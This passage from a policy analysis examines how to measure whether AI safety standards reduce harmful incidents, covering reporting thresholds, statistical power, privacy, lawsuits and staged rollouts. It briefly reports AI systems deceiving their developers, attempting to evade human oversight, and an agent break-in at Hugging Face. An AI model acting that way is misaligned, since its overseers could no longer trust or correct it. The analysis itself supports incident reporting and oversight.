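If a record contains only the most severe events, a standard that makes events less severe will appear to make them less frequent. Suppose a safeguard halves the number of people hurt in every event, and the record includes only events that hurt more than 50. An event that would have hurt 200 people now hurts 100 and stays in the record, but one that would have hurt 80 now hurts 40 and drops out.

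The effect is easy to calculate with the Pareto distribution, which models losses with rare extremes. With an exponent of 1.2, the average severity of events above a threshold is always six times the threshold, or 300 people here. If a safeguard halves the severity of every event, 56% of the recorded events (1 − 0.5^1.2) drop below the threshold and out of the record, but those that remain still hurt 300 people on average. Although the safeguard prevented no events, an analyst would conclude that it had prevented more than half of them and made none milder.

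If only events that hurt more than 50 people are recorded, and none occur, the record is empty both before and after a safeguard is introduced, and researchers can't see its benefit. A lower threshold would solve much of the problem, especially if companies reported the number of deaths and injuries and the cost of the damage as well as a severity grade. Researchers could then apply a different scale later.

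The threshold also has to stay the same. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. Updates may well be necessary as technology improves, but each could change which events enter the record, as the 2025 change to crash reporting did for driverless cars. Reporting under both the old and new definitions for a year would show how much of any change in the count came from the new definition.

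### Proposals to report more

The July break-in at Hugging Face fell below California's threshold, state officials said, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, makes seven recommendations, several of which would also improve the data for attribution:

- Reporting near misses would supply more events and show changes in severity below the level of actual harm.
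- Covering training, testing and internal use would bring in incidents like the one at Hugging Face.
- Better methods of tracing an AI agent to its developer would help identify the system involved.
- Rules on what data developers must keep would help investigators establish which safeguards were in force.

The other three are independent investigations of serious cases, trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and compulsory plans to fix failures. None of the seven is about exposure. GovAI aims to learn from individual incidents. A good investigation can find the cause of a break-in without a count of how many times the agents behaved well, but evaluating a standard requires that count.

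Some politicians and companies also want broader reporting. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked state agencies to advise by 16 November on extending the duty to a range of loss-of-control incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed in Congress, would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity, including attempts to evade human oversight, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

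*Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, by Wei and Heim, focuses more on how to organise reporting. They studied nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability. People are less willing to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest considering separate systems for the two purposes, and separate channels for people who see different parts of a problem. The US aviation regulator, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians.

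The number of voluntary reports depends on people's willingness to file them, which makes trends harder to measure. A short compulsory form with the seven items would give more comparable counts, while a confidential voluntary system could collect the longer accounts that explain what went wrong.

### Cost, privacy and lawsuits

Industry groups opposed SB 53 partly because of the work it would require. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that it would make developers spend time and resources on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws* reports that a representative of software companies told Stateline vague reporting duties would add to the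 companies' operational burdens.

The first complaint also supports recording ordinary harms, which SB 53 mostly leaves out. The second is a reason to keep the form short and define its terms precisely. Companies could also save work by reporting every serious event but only a random 1% of minor ones. Analysts would multiply the number of minor events reported by 100, which gives the right total on average but with a wider margin of error.

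Privacy is a harder problem because investigating an event may require records of what a user typed. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging such data raises privacy concerns even when companies remove names or aggregate it. Exposure data is much less sensitive because it consists of totals. Companies could keep full logs only for harmful events and a small random sample of ordinary use, and let approved researchers study them on secure computers.

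Companies also treat usage figures as trade secrets. They could instead publish an index in which use in the first month equals 100. If the index rises to 150 while harmful events rise from 50 to 60, events per use have fallen by 20%, whatever the actual number of users. Readers could use such indexes to compare how the rates of harmful events per use change at two companies, but not the rates themselves.

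The risk of lawsuits may be the biggest deterrent to companies documenting harm. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a company's written account of a harm is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to obtain in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, suggests that company lawyers should turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to liability, and that governments should start with security incidents, which are less contentious.

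That may make products safer, but it won't help outsiders measure harm unless someone also counts the incidents. Legal protection for honest reports, as GovAI proposes, could produce better data, but it might also make it harder for victims to get compensation. A narrow version could protect only the report, leaving victims free to use other evidence. Legal protection would also raise the reporting rate, so it should start well before the standard that researchers want to evaluate.

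### Building an evaluation into a standard

A standard is much easier to evaluate if regulators plan the study before the standard takes effect. The first step is to collect baseline data, preferably for at least a year. SB 53's duties to report and to follow a safety framework began together, so its reports provide no baseline. California's companion-chatbot reports will have the same weakness. The EU still has almost a year before its first high-risk rules apply, enough time to gather some data on incidents and use.

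A regulator could then introduce the standard in stages. It could divide the covered systems into three groups, draw lots for the order, and start one group every six months. The groups still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have already started. Every group eventually gets the protection, so this method is easier to defend than a trial that withholds it permanently.

There are too few frontier developers to test a safeguard by introducing it company by company. With only six, one unusual company could determine the result. It would be better to introduce the safeguard in stages within each company, by user or region, as long as the company can switch it on for some and not others. This suits a default setting or a warning, but not a rule about how to train a model that all users share.

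Laws that start at different times in different states don't necessarily create a staged rollout either. Illinois's frontier AI law takes effect in January 2027, with independent audits from 2028. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard, because developers operate the same models everywhere.

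The EU may have unintentionally created a better comparison. Orrick notes that high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 will be exempt unless companies substantially modify them, so old and new systems will operate side by side under different rules. The two groups will not be perfectly alike, because companies may rush out products before the deadline or put off improvements to keep the exemption. The comparison also requires incident data from the exempt systems, which may not exist if the exemption covers the reporting duty.

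Evaluators need a fixed protocol that applies the same definitions and puts the same effort into finding events in every group. The people who grade severity should not know whether the standard applied. Otherwise, they may judge borderline cases in the direction they expect.

Evaluators should also choose the main outcome in advance, because otherwise they could pick whichever result looks favourable. If a standard has no effect and they test 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

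### How many events are enough?

Suppose a regulator wants to detect a 30% fall in harmful events. Two groups have equal exposure, and only one has the safeguard. The usual aim is 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the safeguard does nothing. The number of events needed comes from this formula:

1/m₀ + 1/m₁ = (ln 0.7 ÷ 2.8)²

Here m₀ is the number of events in the unprotected group and m₁ is the number in the protected group. If events are independent, the left side is approximately the variance of ln(m₁/m₀). The 0.7 is the ratio m₁/m₀ after a 30% fall, and the 2.8 is 1.96 for the 5% significance level plus 0.84 for 80% power.

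The right side equals 0.0162. Since m₁ is 0.7 times m₀, the left side is 2.43 ÷ m₀. The regulator therefore needs about 150 events in the unprotected group and 105 in the other. At ten events per million uses without the safeguard, that means 15 million uses in each group. Smaller effects require far more events:

| Fall in events | Unprotected group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 24 |
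| 30% | 150 | 105 |
| 20% | 354 | 283 |
| 10% | 1,491 | 1,342 |

These numbers apply only if the groups would have had the same rate without the safeguard. Difference-in-differences doesn't require equal rates, but it uses four counts instead of two, each with its own random error. Detecting the same 30% fall would therefore take about 1,010 events in total rather than 255, assuming equal exposure and similar starting rates.

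Harmful events that share a cause add less information than independent ones. If every fault in a model produced five harmful events, 150 events would represent only 30 faults, and the regulator would need about five times as many events.

Current laws on frontier models are unlikely to capture this many events. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (November 2026), no incident disclosed by the leading AI companies had caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. California may have received some reports of models that deceived their developers, but even if it received ten reports of all kinds a year, collecting 255 would take about 25 years. California's law also covers every frontier developer, so there would be no unprotected group for comparison. The EU's threshold for high-risk systems is much lower, since a single death is enough, so it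 may eventually yield enough events.

The Loss of Control Observatory found 698 less serious incidents in five months from posts on X alone. With exposure data and a suitable comparison group, that many independent events would be more than enough to detect a 30% fall. Researchers would still have to judge whether a standard that reduces these incidents also reduces more serious ones. For example, a filter that catches careless mistakes may do little to stop a determined attacker.
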